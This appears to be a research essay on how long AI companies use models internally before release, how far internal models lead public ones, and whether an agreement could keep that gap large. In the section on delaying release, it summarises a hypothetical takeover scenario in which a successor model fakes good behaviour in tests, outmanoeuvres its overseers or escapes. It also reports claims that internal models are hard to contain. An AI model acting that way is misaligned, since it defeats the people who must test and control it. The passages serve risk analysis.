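| Claude 3.5 Opus | by December 2024 | promised for 2024 | – | none | at least 23 months | SemiAnalysis, through Understanding AI | one firm's account |
| GPT-5 | four weeks before launch | August 2025 | – | August 2025 | at least 4 weeks | miclchen | minimum only |
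| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April, after a leak on 26 March | some weeks before 7 April | none | almost 9 months | Anthropic | exact start |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | unclear | 9 June 2026 | Mythos 5, 9 June | Fable 5, 9 June | unclear | Anthropic | release firm, start missing |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | by about 11 May 2026 | May 2026 | – | none known | at least 6 months if still withheld | Transformer | status after July uncertain |
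| Anthropic's Model 2 | by 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | – | none planned | at least 4 months | thezvi, Axios | latest possible start |
| GPT-6 Astra | by 14 August 2026 | August 2026 | 3 September | promised within days | at least 3 weeks | Axios, Willison | minimum only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | by late September 2026 | cancelled before launch | – | none | at least 7 weeks | Xataka | minimum only |
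| Gemini 4 Argon | by 30 September 2026 | 30 September | 30 September | promised after more tests | unclear | Xataka | status after early October uncertain |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by 1 November 2026 | 9 November | partner preview, undated | 9 November | at least 8 days | Mediasat, Denar | minimum only |

Ten of these rows have a usable number. If we treat every minimum as the actual lag, the lags range from eight days to 23 months, with a median of about five months. Five of these models never reached the public. Without them, the range is eight days to ten months and the median is four weeks.

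Both medians depend heavily on which models the table includes. miclchen's list has eight more launches, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5, for which the only evidence is how long an outside tester had the model. Adding those eight lowers the median for released models to twelve days and the median for all eighteen models to between two and three weeks. The medians fall because the sample now has more models for which outsiders can prove a lag of only a week or two, not because the true lags are shorter.

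The longest lag in the table, for Claude 3.5 Opus, is the least interesting, because as of late 2026 the public has long had much better models. For models that a company has abandoned, the date when the public got an equally good model would be more informative.

### How the record misleads

Lags for older models are measured from earlier points in development than lags for newer ones. Buck and Anders date GPT-4 from the end of pretraining and o1 from the first sign of the underlying work, while the lags for GPT-5, Astra and Fable 5.2 start from the latest date staff could have received the model. Some of the apparent fall from seven or ten months to a few weeks must come from this difference. The error can be large. If Anthropic had not published the February date for Mythos Preview, the first evidence of the model would be the leak of 26 March, and the lag before the April announcement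 would look like twelve days instead of six weeks.

Tables of completed releases also tend to make recent lags look short, because they leave out models that companies are still holding back. Suppose a company starts using ten models internally on 1 September, then releases five after four weeks and the other five after a year. On 17 November, someone who looks only at released models finds a median lag of four weeks and concludes that the company is fast, because the five slower models are not out yet. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they have standard methods for using the fact that a patient survived at least that long. Those methods need a start date for each case, which AI companies seldom publish.

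Selection can also bias the numbers in either direction. Companies and journalists give most attention to remarkable models, so the table contains more long holds than a random sample would. But it can't include models that their developers never mention. In November, Mills's sources described unreleased models that were far stronger than the public ones, and those models have no dates. Mediasat mentions an "earlier research version of Claude" that spent eleven days on a mathematical proof, without giving a date or name. The startup Physical Superintelligence said it had used a non-public Anthropic model for a proof of its own. According to Denar, Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that this model was Fable 5.2.

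Even a company that reports regularly can use a model internally for months before mentioning it in a report. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and each one describes the situation about a month earlier. A model that entered internal use just after one report's coverage date could therefore go unmentioned for four to seven months. The quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires may already contain better information. An earlier draft of the law would have made them public, but Transformer reports that companies opposed this and the legislature dropped it.

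### Was 2026 a break?

The dates don't show that release lags generally grew longer in 2026. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. OpenAI launched Astra less than a month after a public warning about its hacking abilities. Most companies still seem to release most of what they intend to sell fairly soon after it is ready, as Buck and Anders described.

Companies have changed how they handle some of their strongest models. Between GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, there is no recorded case of a leading developer announcing a new model and refusing to sell it on safety grounds. In 2026 Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before its launch, and Google initially limited Argon to a restricted group. This looks like a real change in declared policy, but the evidence for a change in hidden practice is much weaker. Outsiders know of Model 2 only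 because Anthropic now publishes risk reports, and the first report under its new safety policy dates from February 2026. If the company had a similar model in 2025, outsiders might never have heard of it. Claude 3.5 Opus suggests that such models existed even in 2024.

None of the lags in the table came from an agreement among companies, so they show roughly how long a gap lasts when each company decides for itself. For general ability, the public got a substitute for Mythos Preview after three and a half months, and a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of its cancellation. An agreement would have to hold models back for longer than that to add much to what companies already do alone. Anthropic has restricted hacking ability for much longer without any agreement, while selling the same underlying model for everything else. Fable's customers still get the older Opus 4.8 for hacking.

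The earlier cases give some reason to think that an agreement could lengthen the lags. OpenAI took about seven months to release GPT-4 and kept the work behind o1 private for about ten, when its lead over rivals was larger. If Buck and Anders are right that competition later forced companies to release sooner, an agreement that removed this competition might restore the longer lags. They also expect longer lags without an agreement if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its models speed up its own research. But this reasoning rests on two old cases with doubtful start dates, and GPT-4 may have taken seven months because OpenAI had never prepared a model like it for public release.

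## How far ahead internal models are, by measurement and by insiders' accounts

Release dates show how long a company withheld a model, but a long delay matters little if the model is only slightly better than public ones. To judge the size of the lead, outsiders need either a test run on both internal and public models or accounts from people who have used both. Until late 2026 they had very little of either. On 22 November, OpenAI published a series of measurements running from GPT-3.5 to a model it hadn't released. Two days later, Axios reported what more than two dozen people had said about the models inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sources indicate that internal models are ahead of public ones, but their accounts of how far ahead are hard to reconcile.

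### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

Pachocki reports one number per model, its log-perplexity. A language model reads text one token at a time and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, a tester takes text that it didn't see in training and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

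log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / *N*

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would score about 1.03, and three quarters of that comes from the token with probability 0.1. Raising *e* to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

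The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times. The perplexities and probabilities in the table are calculated from Pachocki's figures, assuming those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | fluent conversation |
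| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A model that Pachocki doesn't name | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | unknown |

On OpenAI's chart, thezvi sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, which is on sale, and then a further gap to the next internal model. Two other figures limit how large that gap can be. Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, placed this in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI release than GPT-6.2. Pachocki writes about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as one OpenAI has yet to enter. If GPT-6.2 scores below about 0.82 and the internal model is still above 0.70, the two are less than 0.12 apart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 0.08 apart, so the gap could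 be anything from a minor improvement to more than a full generation.

A small difference might still matter a lot. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says the groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to the model at 0.76. He describes a single Slack thread where colleagues saw one answer after another to questions they had long thought about. thezvi accepts the story but doubts that it shows what caused the jump. Nearly everything about these models improved together, including log-perplexity and mathematical ability, so better post-training in the same months could have caused much of the improvement.

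### Why a lower score is hard to read as a lead

Log-perplexity covers pretraining only, as Pachocki concedes. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable but leaves its log-perplexity unchanged. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same log-perplexity, although almost three years separate them. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, they are 28 points apart. GPT-4.5 (February 2025) does about as well on log-perplexity as GPT-5.5 (April 2026), so ranking OpenAI's models by this measure at the end of 2025 would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of the newer and better GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this could happen. OpenAI had turned to scaling up post-training on a smaller model, and GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

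Log-perplexity could therefore understate or overstate an internal model's practical lead. It will show no gap if staff have the same base model as customers but with better post-training and more computing time. It will show a gap when the company has just finished pretraining an excellent base model, even if nobody can use that model for much yet.

The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and each model's negative logarithms add up to 800 over the file. One model's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.80. The other cuts it into 900 longer tokens, which gives 0.89. That difference comes entirely from the tokenizers, yet it is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

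OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Newer tokenizers with larger vocabularies tend to produce fewer, longer tokens, so an uncorrected chart would make the later models look worse than they are. Part of the apparent lack of improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 might therefore not be real. Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer, so its 0.819 is directly comparable. For other companies, Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the file's length in bytes rather than by the number of tokens.

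The result also depends on the choice of text. Free Press Journal notes that Pachocki admitted code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. More broadly, *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers usually report one perplexity for a mix of texts, which hides how well the model handles each kind. The paper introduces a benchmark that scores models on 546 separate domains. A single figure for OpenAI's own code may be a good measure of how useful a model is to OpenAI's engineers but a weaker measure of its knowledge of, say, virology.

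OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. In a small sample, a few unusual files can move the average, and here successive generations of models differ by only a few hundredths. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

Even with plenty of data, nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go, except that it can't reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable. If a public model scores 0.78 and an internal one 0.74, the internal model has removed about a tenth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.40, but almost a third if the floor is 0.65. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain matters more. The gap in ability could therefore grow even if the gap in log-perplexity stays the same.

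Several of these problems matter mainly when comparing different companies. OpenAI can measure its own gap by scoring its public and internal models on the same text with the same tokenizer. thezvi argues that other companies should at first publish just how their own models compare with one another over time, whether or not the numbers are comparable across companies. Anthropic has published no such figures, and thezvi suggests a legal reason. The company recently listed its shares and is in a quiet period until 14 December, and American securities law could expose it to claims over figures it left out of its prospectus.

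Even if a company published a trustworthy gap in log-perplexity, outsiders would still not know what the internal model can do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Pachocki himself stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Some prediction may be possible, though. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. But the paper predicts from the budget rather than from perplexity, and it predicts scores on known tests, whereas the mathematics results that surprised OpenAI's staff were not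 on any standard test.

### How quickly outsiders catch up

Outsiders can measure how far open-weight models trail the closed models on sale much better than they can measure how far released models trail internal ones. Epoch AI puts the average open-weight lag since January 2026 at four months and 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, but the two figures seem inconsistent. The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so four months of average progress is about 5 points.

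Most of the difference probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The first closed model above that level in Epoch AI's table is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But Gemini 3 Pro had jumped straight to 153.5, and by 20 April the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7. The gap of about 6 points therefore has two parts:

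- Gemini 3 Pro overshot Kimi K2.6's level by 1.9 points on the day it appeared.
- The closed frontier then rose by 4.3 points over the next five months.

The overshoot adds to the gap in points but not in months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the gap grew from about 6 points to almost 8 while the lag stayed at five months. If closed models typically overshoot by about 3 points, we would expect an average gap of 8 points and four months. Other factors may contribute, since progress in any four months can be faster or slower than the yearly average, and the lower end of Epoch AI's confidence interval is 7 points.

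A small difference in score can also change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1, another Chinese open-weight model, came out on 7 April with 149.94 points. GPT-5 had reached 150.00 eight months earlier, so GLM-5.1 counts as eight months behind. If it had scored three points higher, still well inside its confidence interval, the first closed model to match it would have been Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been less than five months. One model's lag is therefore weak evidence, and even the average deserves some caution.

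The comparison of 17 benchmarks, which found open models four to six months behind closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, measures the lag on each benchmark separately instead of using a composite score. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones the following January, a lag of 4.3 months. The comparison covers about 110 such crossings. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

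Epoch AI's estimate of four months is at the bottom of the range for public tests and far below the range for private ones. Any tuning to public questions makes the gap look too small in an index that includes public benchmarks. Private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to access open models while keeping the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. The three reasoning benchmarks, where open models lag most, are all private, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of subject. The lag on new problems is probably more than four months, but it may be shorter than the private tests suggest.

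These estimates all leave out the time before a closed model goes on sale. Adding one or two months of internal use would put the best open-weight developers about five to six months behind the best internal models by Epoch AI's figure, and nine to twelve months behind by the private tests. A withheld model such as Mythos Preview could widen the gap, since its period of internal use has no fixed end.

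These lags also depend on what the closed companies sell. Buck and Anders think open-weight developers probably trained their models with substantial distillation from closed models, so the gap in ability understates how far behind those developers' own methods are.

Almost no shared measurement exists for closed rivals. The exception is Microsoft's 0.819, which shows Microsoft roughly level in pretraining with an OpenAI model that OpenAI has since surpassed. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case.

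### What people close to the companies say

Buck estimates that working inside an AI company is worth about 2.5 months of foresight. He imagines a crystal ball that would tell him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now, and asks how large *n* would have to be for him to value it as much as an employee's access to private information. He values information by how much it helps make AI go well, so he gives the most weight to how companies train models to behave and respond to safety problems, less to what new models can do, and least to algorithms.

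The number is therefore a poor measure of capability, and it may well be too low for most readers. Buck regularly talks to company researchers and hears industry rumours, so he compares an employee with an unusually well-informed outsider. He also leaves out the advantage of using the newest models. Outsiders read Mythos Preview's test results about six weeks after Anthropic's staff got the model, but reading the results didn't let anyone do research with it. Employees don't know everything, though. Buck thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the company's chief executive, and must wait like everyone else for news of rival companies.

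The figure comes from Buck and an unknown number of company staff he asked. He says he isn't very sure of it and would like someone to do a proper survey.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics and five came from other companies or nonprofits. They were asked whether companies would release future models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company, on government or on which version was for sale.

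The paper's abstract gives a larger number of people, 17 of 25, who expected advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved" for companies or governments. That number may include some of the people with mixed views, since a company can reserve its best system and sell a weaker one. The count out of 20 is safer to use because it is reported with the alternatives people could have chosen.

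The interviewees' reasons are probably more useful than the totals:

- Twelve brought up the competitive advantage of keeping a research tool from rivals, and ten the shortage of compute. One former employee of a leading company estimated that $100,000 of compute might do research work worth $1,000,000 in salary, in which case selling access would waste it.
- Ten thought that the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release. A startup founder said that people overrate secrecy because companies must keep raising money and showing growth.
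- Three doubted that a company could keep such a lead even if it tried, since employees move, spies steal and other people have the same ideas.

Few of the 182 accepted, and people who take recursive self-improvement seriously are probably overrepresented among those who did, because Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on the subject and others through earlier interviewees' contacts. An AI model sorted the answers into the categories. One author alone developed the themes behind the list of reasons, and nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. The interviews took place before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. They show that many researchers expected a gap to open, and why, but they don't show how large it was at the time.

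In the Axios report, sources told Mills that existing internal models are "far more powerful" than the public ones and hard to contain in internal tests, and that recent breakthroughs have shocked the companies' own researchers. But they also said that no internal model yet surpasses people in virtually every field.

The report has more than two dozen sources, a large number for a story of this kind, but all are anonymous and some work outside the two companies. People who talk to a reporter about dangerous models are more likely to be worried than the average employee, and they may describe the models that worry them most. Stories of astonishing secret models also help companies sell shares or raise money, which is a reason for caution, but that motive doesn't fit this report especially well because its sources say many employees doubt the companies can release these models safely. The larger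 problem is that "far more powerful" is not a measurement and could mean a year's progress in every area or a leap in mathematics and hacking alone.

Mills mentions two results from unreleased models that other people can examine. An Anthropic mathematician used one model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. These results are better evidence of ability than an unnamed employee's description. But measuring the gap fairly would require giving the best public model the same problems, computing time and expert help.

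Spending is another indirect sign. Willison (2026) noticed in an OpenAI chart that the median researcher there spent about $150 to $165 a day on AI coding agents in early July 2026 and roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had received the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the roughly fourfold increase suggests that researchers found the new model useful enough to use more, though it could also reflect a higher cost per task.

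### Where the measurements and the accounts meet

OpenAI's chart, the published results of Mythos Preview, Mills's sources and the mathematics all suggest that the leading companies have better models than they sell. They also indicate that the gap is uneven. Cybersecurity and mathematics come up repeatedly, both in Pachocki's account of what appeared below 0.8 and in what employees told Mills. An average such as the ECI would understate a lead concentrated in a few fields.

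Buck's figure and the accounts given to Mills disagree about the size of the gap. At 15 ECI points a year, 2.5 months of progress is about 3 points. GPT-5.5 scored 2 points more than GPT-5.4, which came out seven weeks earlier, and few people would have called GPT-5.5 far more powerful. Either Buck's figure is too small for late 2026, progress has sped up, or the people who spoke to Mills had particular fields in mind.

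Each has some support. Buck's figure isn't an estimate of capability. Pachocki says OpenAI's pretraining accelerated steeply in 2026, mostly because of long-term investment in research and compute and to a smaller extent because of automation. A lead of a few months may therefore represent more progress now than it did a year earlier. As of July, Anthropic described its unreleased Model 2 in a risk report as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A lead of a few months in general ability, with a much larger one in mathematics and hacking, would fit most of the evidence, but nobody has tested this directly.

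To test it, someone would have to run the same new, private questions on the best internal and best public models on the same day, with equal computing time. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI have access to some unreleased models and could perhaps do this for that company. To measure the whole capability gap, they would also need access to Anthropic's and Google's internal models. The evidence includes almost nothing about Google, which has no published log-perplexity series and does not appear in Mills's account.

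The evidence also comes from companies that compete with each other and have no agreement to hold anything back. OpenAI's internal lead over its own customers is weak evidence of whether a rival could match the internal model next month. If a rival did so and released its model, the gap would close. Pachocki's figures could help answer that question if other companies published comparable ones, which is partly why he wants limits on development based on them. So far only Microsoft has published comparable figures.

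## What theory says about holding a large gap by agreement

An agreement to keep the capability gap large would have to deal with outsiders that build and sell equally good AI models, and with members that cheat. Economists and computer scientists published several mathematical models of these problems in 2026, though much of the reasoning needs only simple algebra. The numbers in the mathematical models are illustrative and useful mainly for finding out which assumptions matter.

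### Why anyone would want a large gap

The main argument comes from computer security. A defender has to find a flaw in a program, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. If both sides get a better AI model on the same day, both speed up, but the defender still has more steps to finish.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a game around this difference. An AI company decides how many weeks defenders may use a new model before everyone else gets it. A defender and an attacker then race over a few software flaws. In each one-week round, a side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on its model. A panel of five simulated security experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated these chances from benchmark results. The panel gave an attacker using Mythos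 Preview a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit.

A step with success chance κ takes 1/κ weeks on average, so we can add up the average times for a single flaw:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
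| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | defender, by 1.5 weeks |

When both sides upgrade, everyone gets faster but the attacker's head start doubles. When only the defender upgrades, the defender finishes first. (The table leaves out the attacker's other route, which is to work backwards from a published patch. It also leaves out the nine weeks or so that a patch takes to reach all users.)

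In the full game, the company does best by giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before everyone else. Attack frequency is then 0.27, compared with 0.34 under immediate public release. Withholding the model from both attackers and defenders does worse, because defenders also have only the older tools. This supports limited release, since a model that only its developer's staff can use does little to protect anyone else's software.

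The 24-week figure is much less certain than the general finding that defenders should get some head start, which held in 80% to 95% of the simulations in which Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates. There are no public data on what a week of delay costs an AI company, so they tried a range of costs and picked one from the part of the range where an intermediate delay is best. With one flaw instead of two, the best delay drops to 12 weeks, and real software has far more than two.

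The most important simplification is that the game has only one AI company, so the attacker's tools can't improve until that company releases its model. In reality, a competitor may sell an equally good model first.

Another reason to want a large gap is that a public model helps competitors' research. People who want the most careful developer to stay in front, or to lead by enough that it can slow down later, may therefore prefer that it keep its best model to itself. The risk of biological weapons is a further reason. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which argues against release delays, accepts that biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does. But it adds that a company can more easily block dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders, so withholding the whole model is less necessary there.

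### The case against delaying release alone

The same essay, written about four months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, argues that delaying a model's release intervenes at the wrong point. It describes a hypothetical AI takeover in two stages. A company first uses a model internally to do AI research and build a stronger successor. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it has both the desire and the ability. The takeover happens after release, but the successor's goals depend on the model that built it. If that model was misaligned, or loyal to a handful of people, a check just before release probably comes too late.

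One could reply that the company should simply never release a dangerous successor. The writer doubts that this would work, for several reasons:

- The successor may be able to fake good behaviour in tests.
- It may outmanoeuvre the people who decide about its release.
- Competition, and the model's extreme usefulness, would push those people towards releasing it.
- It could escape, or somebody could steal it and release it themselves.

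These reasons apply to models that are far better than people at many things. They hardly apply to Mythos Preview. The writer doesn't consider it a significant risk of global catastrophe and would have released it soon after training.

A large gap has drawbacks even if no model tries to take over. Public release lets people see what AI can do, gives outside safety researchers better models to study and work with, and spreads power more widely. The writer thinks limited release to selected partners misses most of these benefits. Delaney and Acharya add that policymakers could also end up knowing less about the most capable systems.

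In his essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (about April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo expected that the first AI system to match the best humans at every mental task would stay secret for some months. Only a few dozen people would then have to work out whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly tiny group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Even if the system turned out to be safe, that group would have unprecedented power. A reader objected that openness wouldn't solve this, because whoever sets the system's goals holds the power, and going public might just move that choice from the company to the president.

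Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would probably find out by spying. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, secrecy hides a lead from the public better than from the competitor it is meant to hold off.

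A company can withhold a model without keeping it secret, however. Anthropic published 244 pages about Mythos Preview while refusing to sell it, and an agreement could require something similar for every withheld model. Kokotajlo goes further and suggests that companies publish their best internal test results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Such an agreement could keep a large gap between insiders and the general public while letting many people check for danger.

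The strongest reply to the case against delay is that delay reduces misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* largely concedes this for the short term, saying that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes the next few months safer. It finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because more defenders can prepare if they see each generation as it arrives, and a hold that ends suddenly confronts the public with a large jump in ability. The game between attacker and defender can't settle the longer-term effect, since it covers only 48 weeks and one new generation of models.

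The writer thinks the biggest downside of release is plausibly that it helps rivals' research. Filters on AI research, like Fable's, could reduce this help, but they also hinder some outside safety researchers. The writer guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside, but doesn't estimate either and admits to being far from confident.

The paper recommends only that companies not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use, which is narrower than its title might suggest. For models nearly able to automate AI research, the writer would go further and have companies release each one to the public *before* using it for their own research, which would make the release lag negative. One can accept this and still want defenders to have a head start on hacking tools, as long as the company doesn't use it to build the next model.

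### The ceiling that followers set

Whether or not a large gap is desirable, an agreement can only hold it up to a point. Suppose the best internal model improves steadily by *g* points a year, and the members of an agreement release each model *L* months after their staff first use it. The best model they sell is then as good as their best internal one was *L* months ago:

capability gap = *g* × *L* / 12

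But the public can also use outsiders' models. If the best outsider trails by a follower lag of *D* months and releases what it builds at once, the public always has something as good as the members' best internal model of *D* months ago. The gap therefore depends on whichever of the two lags is shorter:

capability gap = *g* × min(*L*, *D*) / 12

For example, suppose *g* is 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *D* is 7 months, within the range of five to twelve months that published measurements suggest once internal use is included.

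| Release lag | Gap if there were no outsiders | Gap with outsiders 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 points | 5 points |
| 7 months | 8.75 points | 8.75 points |
| 12 months | 15 points | 8.75 points |
| 18 months | 22.5 points | 8.75 points |

An 18-month hold gives members the same gap of about 9 points as a 7-month hold, but they lose eleven more months of sales. The ceiling on the gap would be about 6 points if followers lagged by five months, and 15 if they lagged by twelve. If outsiders also kept their models internal for three months before release, the ceiling would rise from 8.75 to 12.5 points.

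Making the rule stricter therefore stops helping fairly soon, but adding members can still help. If the developer seven months behind joined the agreement, and the next best outsider were twelve months behind, the ceiling would rise to 15 points.

The ceiling also limits how long a head start defenders can have. Seven months is about 30 weeks, so a 24-week head start is possible only if defenders get the model within about six weeks after the company's own staff do. Mythos Preview's first partners got it about that quickly. The limit will differ from the one in the table if a follower is closer behind in hacking than in general ability, or further behind.

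### When progress stops

Suppose the members stop training stronger models and everyone else continues. At 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, outsiders close a gap of 8.75 points in seven months. If outsiders stop too, the gap stays the same as long as members withhold their best models, and closes as soon as they release them.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of a pause between two rival countries, finds that followers would need longer than this simple sum implies. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly through knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan assumes that this spread closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. When the leader stops, the gap narrows, less knowledge is left to pick up, and the follower slows down. If it picks up *u* times as much from the leader as from its own research at the moment the leader stops,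 and the spread closes a share δ of the gap per month, it catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ months

For example, if a follower is six months (7.5 points) behind and gains 1.25 points a month, 1 from the leader and 0.25 from its own research, then *u* is 4 and δ is 1/7.5, or about 13% a month. Six months after the leader stops, the follower is gaining fewer than 0.6 points a month. It needs about twelve months in total to catch up, so the halted leader has about twice as much time as its six-month lead suggests.

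This result is only as reliable as the assumption about spread. Gan takes the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates that about 80% of the follower's progress must come from the leader for both to be true. Nobody has measured that share. With the same catch-up time, it would have to be 94% if the lag were four months and 58% if the lag were eight.

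The extra time also shrinks during a pause, even though the gap in ability stays the same. Both sides keep adding chips while neither trains a stronger model, so a follower that breaks the pause later can catch up faster. In Gan's fuller calculation, a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at once, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

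### When withholding slows the followers

In Gan's equation, knowledge spreads from the leader's best model whether or not that model is released. But a follower can't distill a model it has no access to, so a release hold might slow followers down and increase the largest gap the hold can sustain.

In the earlier example, the follower is 7.5 points behind and the leader gains 1.25 points a month. If a release hold halves the rate at which knowledge spreads, the gap grows to 11.6 points after a year and eventually settles at 15, with the follower twelve months behind. If the hold stopped the spread completely, the gap would reach 19.5 points after a year and keep growing.

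The second case is unrealistic, since knowledge also moves through published papers, staff who change jobs, and theft. It is hard to say how much of it moves through the outputs of models on sale. Buck and Anders think open-weight developers relied substantially on distillation, which would make a release hold more effective than the simple ceiling suggests, at least against those developers. But the calculations here leave out that customers who can't buy the members' best models may buy from outsiders, who can spend the money on research.

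### When progress speeds up

The same delay produces a larger gap when progress is faster. If *g* doubled to 30 points a year, a seven-month lag would be a gap of 17.5 points.

The effect is larger if AI does much of the research. If ability doubled every six months, someone with a three-month-old model would always be behind by a factor of about 1.4. But if each doubling takes less time than the one before, the factor keeps growing. *Model access for third-parties* gives speed-up forecasts for software research from the AI Futures Project's model, which also cover a six-month delay and a later date. In the table, the insiders' advantage is their speed-up divided by the outsiders'.

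| Date and level of AI | Speed-up for insiders | With models 3 months old | Insiders' advantage | With models 6 months old | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, automates machine-learning engineering | 2.8× | about 2× | 1.4× | about 1.5× | 1.9× |
| February 2029, surpasses human experts in every field | 84× | 9× | 9× | 3.3× | 25× |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700× | 84× | 20× | 9× | 190× |

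In the post's projections, outsiders in May 2029 use three-month-old models and have the 84-fold speed-up that insiders had in February. By May, insiders work 20 times faster than outsiders. The post marks the outsiders' June 2028 figures as guesses, and the other figures are based on the assumption that progress keeps accelerating.

The table also assumes that outsiders keep getting the insiders' models after three or six months. Without those releases, a rival developer would have to keep up through its own research, and a developer whose research runs at 9 times normal speed can't stay three months behind one whose research runs at 84 times. The follower lag would grow, which would raise the ceiling on the gap. An agreement could then keep a very large gap for much longer than today's measurements suggest. Critics of delay worry most about this situation, because a few insiders would be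 doing years of research in weeks with models nobody else had seen.

### When members would keep their promise

Outsiders limit how large the gap can get, but members also have to want to stay in the agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) describes their problem using a standard example from game theory. AI may be safer if everybody slows down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to the others.

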